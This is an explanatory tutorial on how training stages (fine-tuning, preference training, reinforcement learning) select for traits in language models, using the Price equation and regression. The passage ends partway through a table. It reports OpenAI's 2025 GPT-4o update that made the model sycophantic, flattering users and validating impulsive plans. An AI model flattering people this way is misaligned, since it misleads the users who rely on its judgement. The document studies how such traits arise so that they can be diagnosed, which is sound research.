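# How to find out what training selects for in a language model: raters, reward models and preference data

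## How a language model is trained, and where its behaviour can be selected

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chat assistant is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Sometimes an assistant develops a habit that nobody asked for, such as flattering its users or overusing a particular word. The developers then need to find out which part of the training produced the habit.

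Even the people who train a model are often unsure which part of the training selected for a behaviour. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of any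 one change.

To explain a case like this, we need to treat training as a process of selection. A *trait* is any measurable property of a model's answers, such as their length or how often they contain flattery. A *selective pressure* is a feature of training that makes a trait more or less common because of how training scores, chooses or keeps answers with that trait. Selective pressures can enter at any stage of training.

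### The stages of training

| Stage | What varies | What does the choosing | What carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Documents and their proportions | Filters, and the people who set the mixture | The weights (internal numbers) of the model |
| Mid-training | Smaller, specialised mixtures of text | Benchmark scores | One set of weights, sometimes an average of several runs |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Whoever writes or filters the examples | A model that imitates the examples |
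| Preference training | Rival answers to one prompt | Raters: paid annotators, users or other models | New weights, and sometimes a reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | The model's own attempts | A program that checks each attempt | Weights shifted towards attempts that passed |
| Release | Candidate versions | Tests, staff and trial users | The version that the public gets |

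In pretraining, the model is trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and each step raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, whose data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) are all public. Selection at this stage acts through the choice of text, because nobody compares answers.

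Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a much smaller mixture of data, about 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in that mixture to prepare the model for later stages, so a model can learn assistant-like habits before any assistant training. Developers also select among runs at this stage. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained three variants on slightly different mixtures and averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 80.9 across a set of benchmarks, against 79.7 for the best single variant.

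Mid-training also affects the results of later training stages. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning runs that used the same prompts in the same order and differed only in the starting checkpoint. The run that started from a mid-trained model earned 4.3% more reward and broke the required format about a tenth as often. Looking only at the reinforcement learning would not have explained the difference.

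These early stages produce a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. All later training is called *post-training*. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer y, SFT minimises −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The examples need not come from people. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama 3 model on each of two public SFT datasets and asked it about immigration during training. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38, most of it very early in the run. With Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that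 the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in WildChat. If they are right, a trait from GPT-3.5's training passed to the Llama model through the text GPT-3.5 wrote.

### From comparisons to a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Later pipelines adopted and varied their sequence of training steps. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a set of *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

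To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the answers, r(x, A) is the reward of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so A should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons. Rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The formula gives the same probability whether 73% of raters firmly prefer A or every rater wavers and picks A 73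 times in 100.

A *reward model* is a network trained on such pairs to give any answer a score. It is often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Fitting it means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

over all the pairs. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice pulls harder on the weights. The formula has no place for the rater's reasons. Any feature that helps to separate chosen from rejected answers will lower the loss, whether that feature is accuracy, length or a warm tone. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time. The raters themselves agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases.

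Reinforcement learning then trains the language model against these scores. In this setting the model goes by the name *policy*, written π, because it is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x and over answers y sampled from the policy. π₀ is the starting model, usually the SFT model. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were unlikely under π₀. The positive number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π₀. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under π₀ carries a penalty of 0.1 × log 10, or about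 0.23 units of reward. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution of the objective, in which the best policy reweights the starting model's answers according to their reward. They turned that solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

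r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share it, and because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, it cancels. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss becomes

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

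Minimising the DPO loss raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The log ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's serves as the reward. In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy generates no answers during training.

Algorithms that share an objective can still produce different models. The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the optimum, but real runs have limited data and stop early. Bhatia and colleagues held the preference data constant, varied the algorithm and got models with different expressed values. The algorithm is therefore a possible cause of a model's behaviour, along with the data.

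The origin of the pairs also matters, because some preference data involve no rater. Liu and colleagues used pairs in which the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the bigger model's answer is better. Such pairs select for whatever distinguishes the two models, which includes correct reasoning but may also include habits of style.

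### When a program gives the reward

For some tasks a program can check the answer. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code against tests and used scripts to verify that answers obeyed formal constraints in the prompt. In each round of training, the policy writes several attempts at a prompt, the program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Liu and colleagues weighted each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of its group. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is weighted +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The update raises the probability of everything in the successful attempts, including phrasing that had nothing to do with their success. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from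 the group because every reward equals the average.

Training of this kind can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. *Coverage* is how much probability the starting model already gives to a behaviour. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested this limit in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) by rewarding models only when an answer contained an exact film quotation. One model produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Another went from 0.5% to 10%, and a third never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after. Partial credit loosens the limit. When Clay and colleagues also rewarded near misses, the model that had started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%.

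Current pipelines depart from the textbook objective. Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both dropped the KL penalty from this stage, which leaves the policy freer to drift. Liu and colleagues' policy did drift. Training on instruction-following alone raised its score on a test of that skill from 77.1 to 84.1, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 73.2 to 65.2. They then returned to the checkpoint from before this training and trained it to match the probabilities that two frozen teacher models gave for each token of its own answers. The specialised model was the teacher for instruction-following prompts, and a frozen copy of the earlier checkpoint was the teacher for everything else. This kept most of the gain (83.7) and restored the mathematics score (73.4). In a stage like this, traits can pass from a teacher to a student even though no answer is rewarded.

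Developers select again when they choose which version to release, and accidents can decide that choice. Xu and colleagues released their larger model without the last training stage because that stage seemed to damage mathematical ability. After the release, they traced the damage to mismatched settings in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

### Intention, instruction, judgement and signal

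The developers of a language model have an intention for it, which they may publish. The raters get instructions, then make judgements that may or may not follow them. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, receives a signal made from those judgements. People often explain an odd trait by saying "the raters wanted it", which conflates the intention, the instructions, the judgements and the signal.

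The preference training of Apertus 1.5 shows that developers' intentions, the rubrics they write and the scores a rater gives can differ widely, even when a single team controls them all. Xu and colleagues wanted their models to be truthful, helpful, honest and good at following instructions. Their rater was another language model, which used a separate five-point rubric for each quality. The helpfulness rubric called for concise answers but described its two highest grades with the words "extensive" and "in-depth". Across more than six million scored answers, the correlations between the four scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so in practice the rater was giving something close to a single mark for general quality.

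Preference training used a narrower signal still. In the larger model's first round, 24 models answered each prompt and a judge scored the answers. The answer with the highest average score was labelled chosen and the one with the lowest rejected. Three small models supplied 73% of the rejected answers. The judge, itself one of the 24, supplied 21.6% of the chosen ones, and Xu and colleagues accept that it may have favoured its own writing. In the next round, which was the smaller model's only one, a different judge scored only helpfulness. Honesty was an aim throughout, but that round selected for it only to the extent that honest answers also scored well on helpfulness.

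Human raters introduce the same gaps. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritise helpfulness to the user during InstructGPT's training, but asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, as "what we really care about". Raters' votes must also be combined into a training signal, and how this is done can change the outcome. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from the data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

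*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the right way to combine raters' votes depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, their disagreements are errors, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove them. If they provide evidence of what a community finds offensive, a 60–40 split is itself the finding, and a majority vote discards that information. If they have authority to settle the matter as representatives of the public, the voting method has to be fair as well as accurate.

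In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's intention was sound, since its published Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. But the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and those users, who had no rubric, sometimes favoured agreeable answers. A better-worded Model Spec would probably have made no difference, but giving the ratings less weight might have.

To find what in training caused a trait, an investigator first defines the trait precisely enough to count it, then measures it at successive checkpoints to see at which stage it appeared. Next, the investigator examines the raters, the preference data and the reward model, and then the individual training examples that seem to have contributed most to the trait. Finally, the investigator changes the suspected cause, trains again and checks whether the trait changes too.

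## Reward as fitness: calculating which traits training favours

An investigator who knows how a reward scores answers and how often the starting model gave each kind of answer can calculate how common a trait should become. Biologists developed such calculations to relate the fitness of organisms to changes in their traits. The calculation helps distinguish *direct selection*, in which training spreads a trait because the trait itself raises the score, from *indirect selection*, in which the trait spreads because it tends to occur with another trait that raises it.

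### From reward to probability

For a single prompt, with x left out of the notation, the KL-penalised objective of preference training is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π₀ is again the starting model and the sums run over all possible answers y. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

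π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best policy is π*. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An answer that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero whatever its reward, which is the limit that coverage sets.

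Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, but β is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the rewards are spread.

Adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because Z grows by the same factor. Training therefore favours a trait only if answers with it score higher than other answers to the same prompt. For example, if answers to questions about animals score high regardless of their content, animal words will correlate with reward across the whole dataset, but training will not make them more common, so an investigator has to compare answers to the same prompt.

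### The Price equation

In biology, an organism's fitness measures how well it survives and reproduces. The corresponding fitness of an answer y is W(y) = exp(r(y)/β), the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability before rescaling. The mean fitness W̄ is the average of W over the starting model's answers, and it equals Z.

Let z(y) be the value of a trait, for instance 1 if an answer contains a creature metaphor and 0 if it does not. The trait's average is E[z] before training and E[Wz]/W̄ afterwards, with both expectations taken over the starting model's answers. Subtracting one from the other gives

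change in average z = (E[Wz] − W̄ E[z]) / W̄ = Cov(W, z) / W̄

This is the selection term of the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price. A trait spreads if its covariance with fitness is positive and declines if it is negative.

The full equation has a second term. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

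change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where w is W/W̄ and Δz is any change in the trait value of a type itself. An answer is a fixed string of text that either contains a creature metaphor or does not, so Δz is zero when the types are single answers. It need not be zero when the types are broad groups. If "playful answers" is one type, the rate of creature metaphors within that type can change.

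The Price equation is true by definition if fitness means the factor by which each type's share actually changed, and Frank stresses that in this form it only describes the change. If an investigator instead calculates fitness from the rewards and β before looking at the trained model, the equation gives a prediction that can be wrong.

### Playful answers and creature metaphors

An invented example, loosely based on OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins, shows the calculation. Before training, 90% of a model's answers are plain, 8% are playful without a creature metaphor, and 2% are playful with one. A playful answer gets a reward of 1, a creature metaphor adds nothing to the reward, and β is 0.5.

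Plain answers have a fitness of exp(0) = 1, and both kinds of playful answer have a fitness of exp(2), or about 7.39. Multiplying each share by its fitness gives 0.900, 0.591 and 0.148, which add up to 1.639. The new share of creature answers is 0.148 / 1.639, or about 9.0%.

The Price equation gives the same result. E[Wz] is 0.148 and W̄ E[z] is 1.639 × 0.02, or 0.033, so the covariance is 0.115. Dividing by 1.639 gives a rise of 7.0 percentage points, from 2% to 9.0%.

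Creature metaphors have become more than four times as common, although the reward never depended on them. The share of playful answers that contain them was 20% both before and after training, which indicates that selection was indirect. The association between playfulness and creature metaphors in the starting model also limits how common the metaphors can become. With β at 0.1, almost every answer would be playful, but only about 20% of answers would contain creature metaphors.

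If including creatures adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, playful answers with creatures have a reward of 1.5 and a fitness of exp(3), or about 20.1. Their share of all answers rises from 2% to about 21%, and their share of playful answers rises from 20% to about 40%. The increase among playful answers shows direct selection for creatures. A trait can also spread when it lowers the reward. If including creatures instead subtracts 0.3, their share of playful answers falls to 12%, but their share of all answers still rises to 5.2%.

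| Extra reward for a creature | Creature share of all answers after training (2% before) | Creature share of playful answers after training (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 20% |
| +0.5 | 21% | 40% |
| −0.3 | 5.2% | 12% |

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

In the 1980s, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it, a distinction that fits these cases. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he says there is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. If a filter has round holes and all the round marbles in a batch happen to be red, only red marbles get through. There is then selection of red marbles, but the filter selects for roundness.

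If creature metaphors add nothing to the reward beyond what playfulness adds, there is selection for playfulness but only selection of creature metaphors, which become more common because they occur in playful answers. Counting which answers training favoured establishes that there was selection of creature metaphors, but selection for playfulness is a claim about causes and needs other evidence.

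Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which one natural selection favours. For example, hearts both pump blood and make thumping noises, so selection that spreads one trait spreads the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal relation, which experiments can uncover. A biologist could muffle the heart's noise without affecting its pumping, or disable one of two linked genes and then the other. Sober's reply seems right to me, and it applies easily to language models. An investigator can replace the creature in an answer with some other playful image and score both versions. If the score stays the same, the reward did not depend on the creature in particular.

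The result depends on whether the investigator tests the raters or the reward model. Raters might reward only playfulness, while a reward model trained on their choices learns to score responses higher for mentioning creatures, because playful responses often do. Training with that reward model would then select for creatures.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced indirect selection. They labelled multiple-choice questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and fine-tuned a small Gemma model to reason sometimes in English and sometimes in Chinese. The model answered A questions and refused B questions when it reasoned in English, and did the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. They then used reinforcement learning on B questions alone, rewarding only a correct final answer. Chinese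 reasoning on B questions rose from 42% to 97%, although the reward did not depend on language. Selection for correct answers had led to selection of Chinese reasoning.

### Separating correlated traits by regression

Sorting answers into three kinds is enough when only two traits matter, but real answers also differ in length, formatting, warmth, confidence and much else, and many of these traits occur together. Biologists have the same problem when they study the physical traits of organisms. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, addressed it with multiple regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the other measured traits fixed.

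Their method separates a trait's *selection differential* from its *selection gradient*. The differential is the total change that selection produces in the trait's average, from direct and indirect selection together. The gradient measures direct selection alone, and is the slope of fitness on the trait in a regression that also includes the other traits. *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon*, for example, used the number of each fish's returning adult offspring as its fitness. It estimated the gradients with a joint regression on body size and arrival date, and the differentials with a separate regression on each trait.

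For a language model, we can regress reward on traits in the same way:

reward = a + b₁ × playful + b₂ × creature

In the original example, creature answers average a reward of 1 and all other answers average 0.08. A regression on creatures alone gives a slope of 0.92, so creatures appear to raise the reward. Adding playfulness to the regression gives the true rewards, b₁ = 1 for playfulness and b₂ = 0 for creatures. If creatures instead lower the reward by 0.3, the regression on creatures alone still gives a positive slope, 0.62, while the joint regression gives −0.3.

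Regressing relative fitness w in place of reward splits the total change into its parts. With two traits,

change in creatures = Var(creature) × creature slope + Cov(creature, playful) × playful slope

The first product is direct selection and the second is indirect selection. The starting shares give a variance of 0.0196 and a covariance of 0.018. When creatures add nothing to the reward, the fitness slopes are 0 for creatures and 3.90 for playfulness, so the whole 7.0-point rise is indirect. When creatures add 0.5 to the reward, the slopes are 6.71 and 3.38. Of the resulting 19.2-point rise, 13.1 points are direct and 6.1 are indirect.

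Slopes for reward are easier to interpret, but an investigator should convert them with the exponential formula before predicting a change. Dividing the covariance of reward and creatures by β works only when rewards differ by much less than β. In the original example, it would predict a rise of 3.6 points, about half the true figure.

If the rewards for separate traits add up, their effects on fitness multiply. With the extra 0.5, playfulness multiplies fitness by 7.39 and a creature multiplies it by a further 2.72. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward into separate terms for different concepts in the same way, assuming the behaviours are statistically independent. But traits in real answers often interact. A joke may improve a casual reply and spoil a condolence letter, and a regression without a term for that interaction will average the two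 effects.

A more serious weakness is that regression can only hold fixed the traits that someone measured. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* gives nutrition as an example. Well-fed animals may develop a larger trait and also have more offspring, so the trait looks favoured even if it doesn't benefit them.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose that the reward gives 1 for playfulness, 0.6 for vivid imagery and nothing for creatures. Vivid imagery appears in 90% of playful answers with creatures, in 40% of playful answers without them, and in no plain answers. An investigator who measures only playfulness and creatures will find a creature slope of 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.3, all of it due to vivid imagery. The share of playful answers that contain creatures is misleading in the same way, because it rises from 20% to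 about 29% even though the reward gives nothing for creatures. Selection on a trait is therefore "direct" only relative to a particular list of traits.

A longer list of traits reduces that problem, but a regression cannot separate the effects of traits that always occur together. If every playful answer contained a creature, for example, the data would include no playful answer without one for comparison. When traits overlap almost completely, the slopes become unstable, and small changes in the sample can shift the estimated effect from one trait to the other. The investigator then has to edit answers or write new ones so that some have one trait without the other.

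### The replicator equation

The exponential formula gives the end of an ideal training run. The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes the path towards it. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, state it in a form that, for answers with fixed rewards, becomes

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) [r(y) − r̄]

Here r̄ is the policy's current average reward and t is training time. Answers that score above the average become more common, at a rate proportional to how common they already are. As the policy improves, the average rises, so an answer that once scored above it can end up below it and become less common.

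With fixed rewards, the solution to the replicator equation after time t is π₀(y) exp(t r(y)), rescaled to sum to 1, which is the earlier formula with t in place of 1/β. Running the equation for 2 units of time with no KL penalty therefore gives the same policy as training to the optimum with β = 0.5. In this ideal setting, stopping early has the same effect as the KL penalty. Without either, the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring answers.

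Real training uses *policy gradients*, which adjust the model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. The model's last step is a softmax, which turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. Hennes and colleagues show that if each answer has its own logit, ordinary gradient ascent changes that logit at the rate

π(y) [r(y) − r̄]

In the replicator equation, the corresponding rate is r(y) − r̄, without the factor π(y). That factor slows the spread of rare answers, even high-scoring ones, because training has few chances to reinforce an answer the policy seldom gives.

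The difference matters for the creature example. Suppose a toy model has one logit for each of the three kinds of answer, and only playful answers get a reward. The reward for both kinds of playful answer starts 0.9 above the average, so under the replicator equation they spread at the same relative rate. Under plain gradient ascent, the logit for playful answers without creatures initially rises four times as fast, because those answers are four times as common. By the time 45% of answers are playful, creatures appear in only about 10% of the playful ones. A drop from 20% to 10% could therefore occur even though creatures had no effect on the reward.

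Barzdukas and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In a mixture of fixed policies, gradient ascent eventually eliminates every policy that scores below the best, and it widens any initial lead among equally good policies. They also note that *natural* gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, follows the replicator equation exactly and preserves the ratios between equally good policies. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that an idealised, continuous-time version of PPO, an algorithm that developers often use to train language models against reward models, has the same form. So whether a 20% share should stay at 20% depends partly on the algorithm.

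### Where the mathematics stops matching real training

The derivation of the exponential formula assumes that the probability of every answer can move freely. In a language model, all answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the others. For a small step of size η on an answer y to prompt x, the effect on another answer y′ to prompt x′ is roughly

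change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × A(y) × [∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x)]

A(y) is the reward of y minus the average reward. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the dot product in brackets measures how much the two answers move the weights in the same direction. A positive product means rewarding y also makes y′ more likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning through these interactions between examples.

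Training on one set of prompts can change a model's answers to others. In the experiment with Chinese reasoning, the reward applied only to B questions, but the use of Chinese also rose from 40% to 95% on A questions. Accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%, because the model had already learned to refuse them when it reasoned in Chinese. In a related experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model, Barzdukas and colleagues used the same questions under both labels. Training on A raised accuracy on A from 46% to 92% and cut accuracy on B from 44% to zero. They had built the links between behaviours into the models beforehand, so we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the effect. But the experiments do show that selection can act on linked behaviours together, and that a trait may spread to prompts where it wasn't rewarded.

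Gradient updates also differ from selection in a population. Although the policy's possible answers resemble a population, since they vary and training changes how often each one is produced, there is only one set of weights, and each update calculates a direction in which to move it. Anyone who argues from human evolution to the goals of AI systems must account for this difference.

Frank argues that a common structure covers both cases:

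change in parameters = M f + b + ξ

The vector f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, b is any systematic push such as momentum from earlier updates, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection. In a neural network, the optimizer determines M. Adam, for example, builds it from recent gradients. Two optimizers could therefore change a pair of linked traits by different amounts in response to the same rewards. Because answers share weights, training can also raise the probability of an answer that the policy never sampled, if it resembles answers that scored well.

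Real runs also end before they reach the optimum. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that developers usually run GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the average of its group, on a cosine schedule. This schedule shrinks the steps as training goes on, whether or not the policy is near the optimum. The Chinese-reasoning run lasted 200 updates with β at 0.04, which favours a correct answer over a wrong one by a factor of exp(25), about 72 billion. The ideal policy would therefore almost never give a wrong answer to a training question that the starting model had any real chance of getting right. The trained model got 87% of new B questions right, but before the reinforcement learning it already got 88% right when it reasoned in Chinese. The training mostly made the model choose Chinese more often, without making its Chinese reasoning more accurate.

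For these reasons, the β in a configuration file may not reflect how strongly training selected. An investigator can estimate the strength from a trait whose reward is known. Suppose that playful answers in the original example rose only from 10% to 25%. Their odds tripled, so the effective β was 1 / log 3, or about 0.91. Indirect selection alone would then put creature metaphors in about 5% of answers. If they appear in 15%, something else has favoured them, perhaps a direct reward, an unmeasured trait such as vividness, or the influence of other prompts through the shared weights.

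## Finding the stage at which a trait appeared

The calculations above compare how common a trait was before and after a stage of training. An investigator who does not yet know which stage to examine can make the same comparison across the whole pipeline, using the checkpoints that developers save during training.

### Measuring a trait at each checkpoint

The investigator first needs to measure the trait as a rate. "Sycophantic" is too vague to count, but a person or another language model can judge whether an answer praises the user's plan before assessing it. The investigator then varies only the checkpoint, keeping the prompts, sampling temperature, length limit and number of answers per prompt fixed. The prompts should be ones the model never trained on. If a language model does the judging, people should check a sample of its verdicts.

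An investigator can save work by first measuring the trait only at the boundaries between stages, in the base model, the fine-tuned model, the model after preference training and the released version. The investigator can then measure the checkpoints within the stage that shows the largest change. This only narrows the trait's appearance to the interval between two saved checkpoints, which may cover hundreds of updates.

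Small changes between checkpoints may be noise. With 500 independent answers and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, so a checkpoint that scores 12% may be no different from one that scores 10%. Several answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts.

### Giving the base model a fair test

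A base model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. If it rarely flatters the user, that may only be because it rarely answers. Suppose that 30% of a base model's outputs are real answers, and a fifth of those, or 6% of all outputs, are flattering. After fine-tuning, every output is an answer and 22% are flattering. The share of flattering outputs has more than tripled, mostly because the model now answers every time. Among real answers, the share rose only from 20% to 22%.

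The format of the prompt matters too. In *Value Drifts*, the fullest study of this kind, Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question when they tested base models. Another common method is to put a few example answers in the prompt, but the examples may themselves supply the trait. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left examples out for a similar reason in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, yet solved hard problems given enough attempts.

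A chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, can make a base model look worse than it is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For one of these models, much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already reach without the template. Testing a base model in several formats and reporting all the results is therefore safer. If the trait is about as common in one of those formats as it is after post-training, post-training probably did not create it.

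### How fine-tuning and preference training changed models' opinions

Bhatia and colleagues compared checkpoints to study models' political and moral opinions. They started with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries and kept 550 that called for a value judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and sampled five answers to every prompt at each checkpoint. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on its topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

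Two measures describe how the probability of a stance changes during a training stage. *Drift magnitude* is the stance's average probability at the end of the stage minus its average at the start. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning had its effect early in the run. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for Alpaca, and the WildChat shift had a drift time of 0.09, or 9% of the run. That run lasted about 6,000 steps and Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 500, so the drift time corresponds roughly to the first checkpoint, and the shift may have happened even sooner.

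The models came to resemble their training data. Of the WildChat examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the rise in neutrality may therefore have come from models refusing more often, and an investigator who cares about the difference would have to count refusals separately.

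Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on preference pairs with three algorithms: PPO with a reward model, DPO, and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a set margin. The pairs came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used public datasets.

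They concluded that this stage caused little or no drift because, in most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, training the model to prefer one of them does not directly favour support for immigration.

But some of the shifts they called minimal were sizeable. On UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. Both are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that they attributed to fine-tuning on Alpaca.

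To test their explanation, they widened the gap between the answers. A larger Qwen model wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. Some runs treated the supportive answers as chosen, and others treated the opposing answers as chosen. The table gives the change in the favoured stance for the smaller Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Topic and favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
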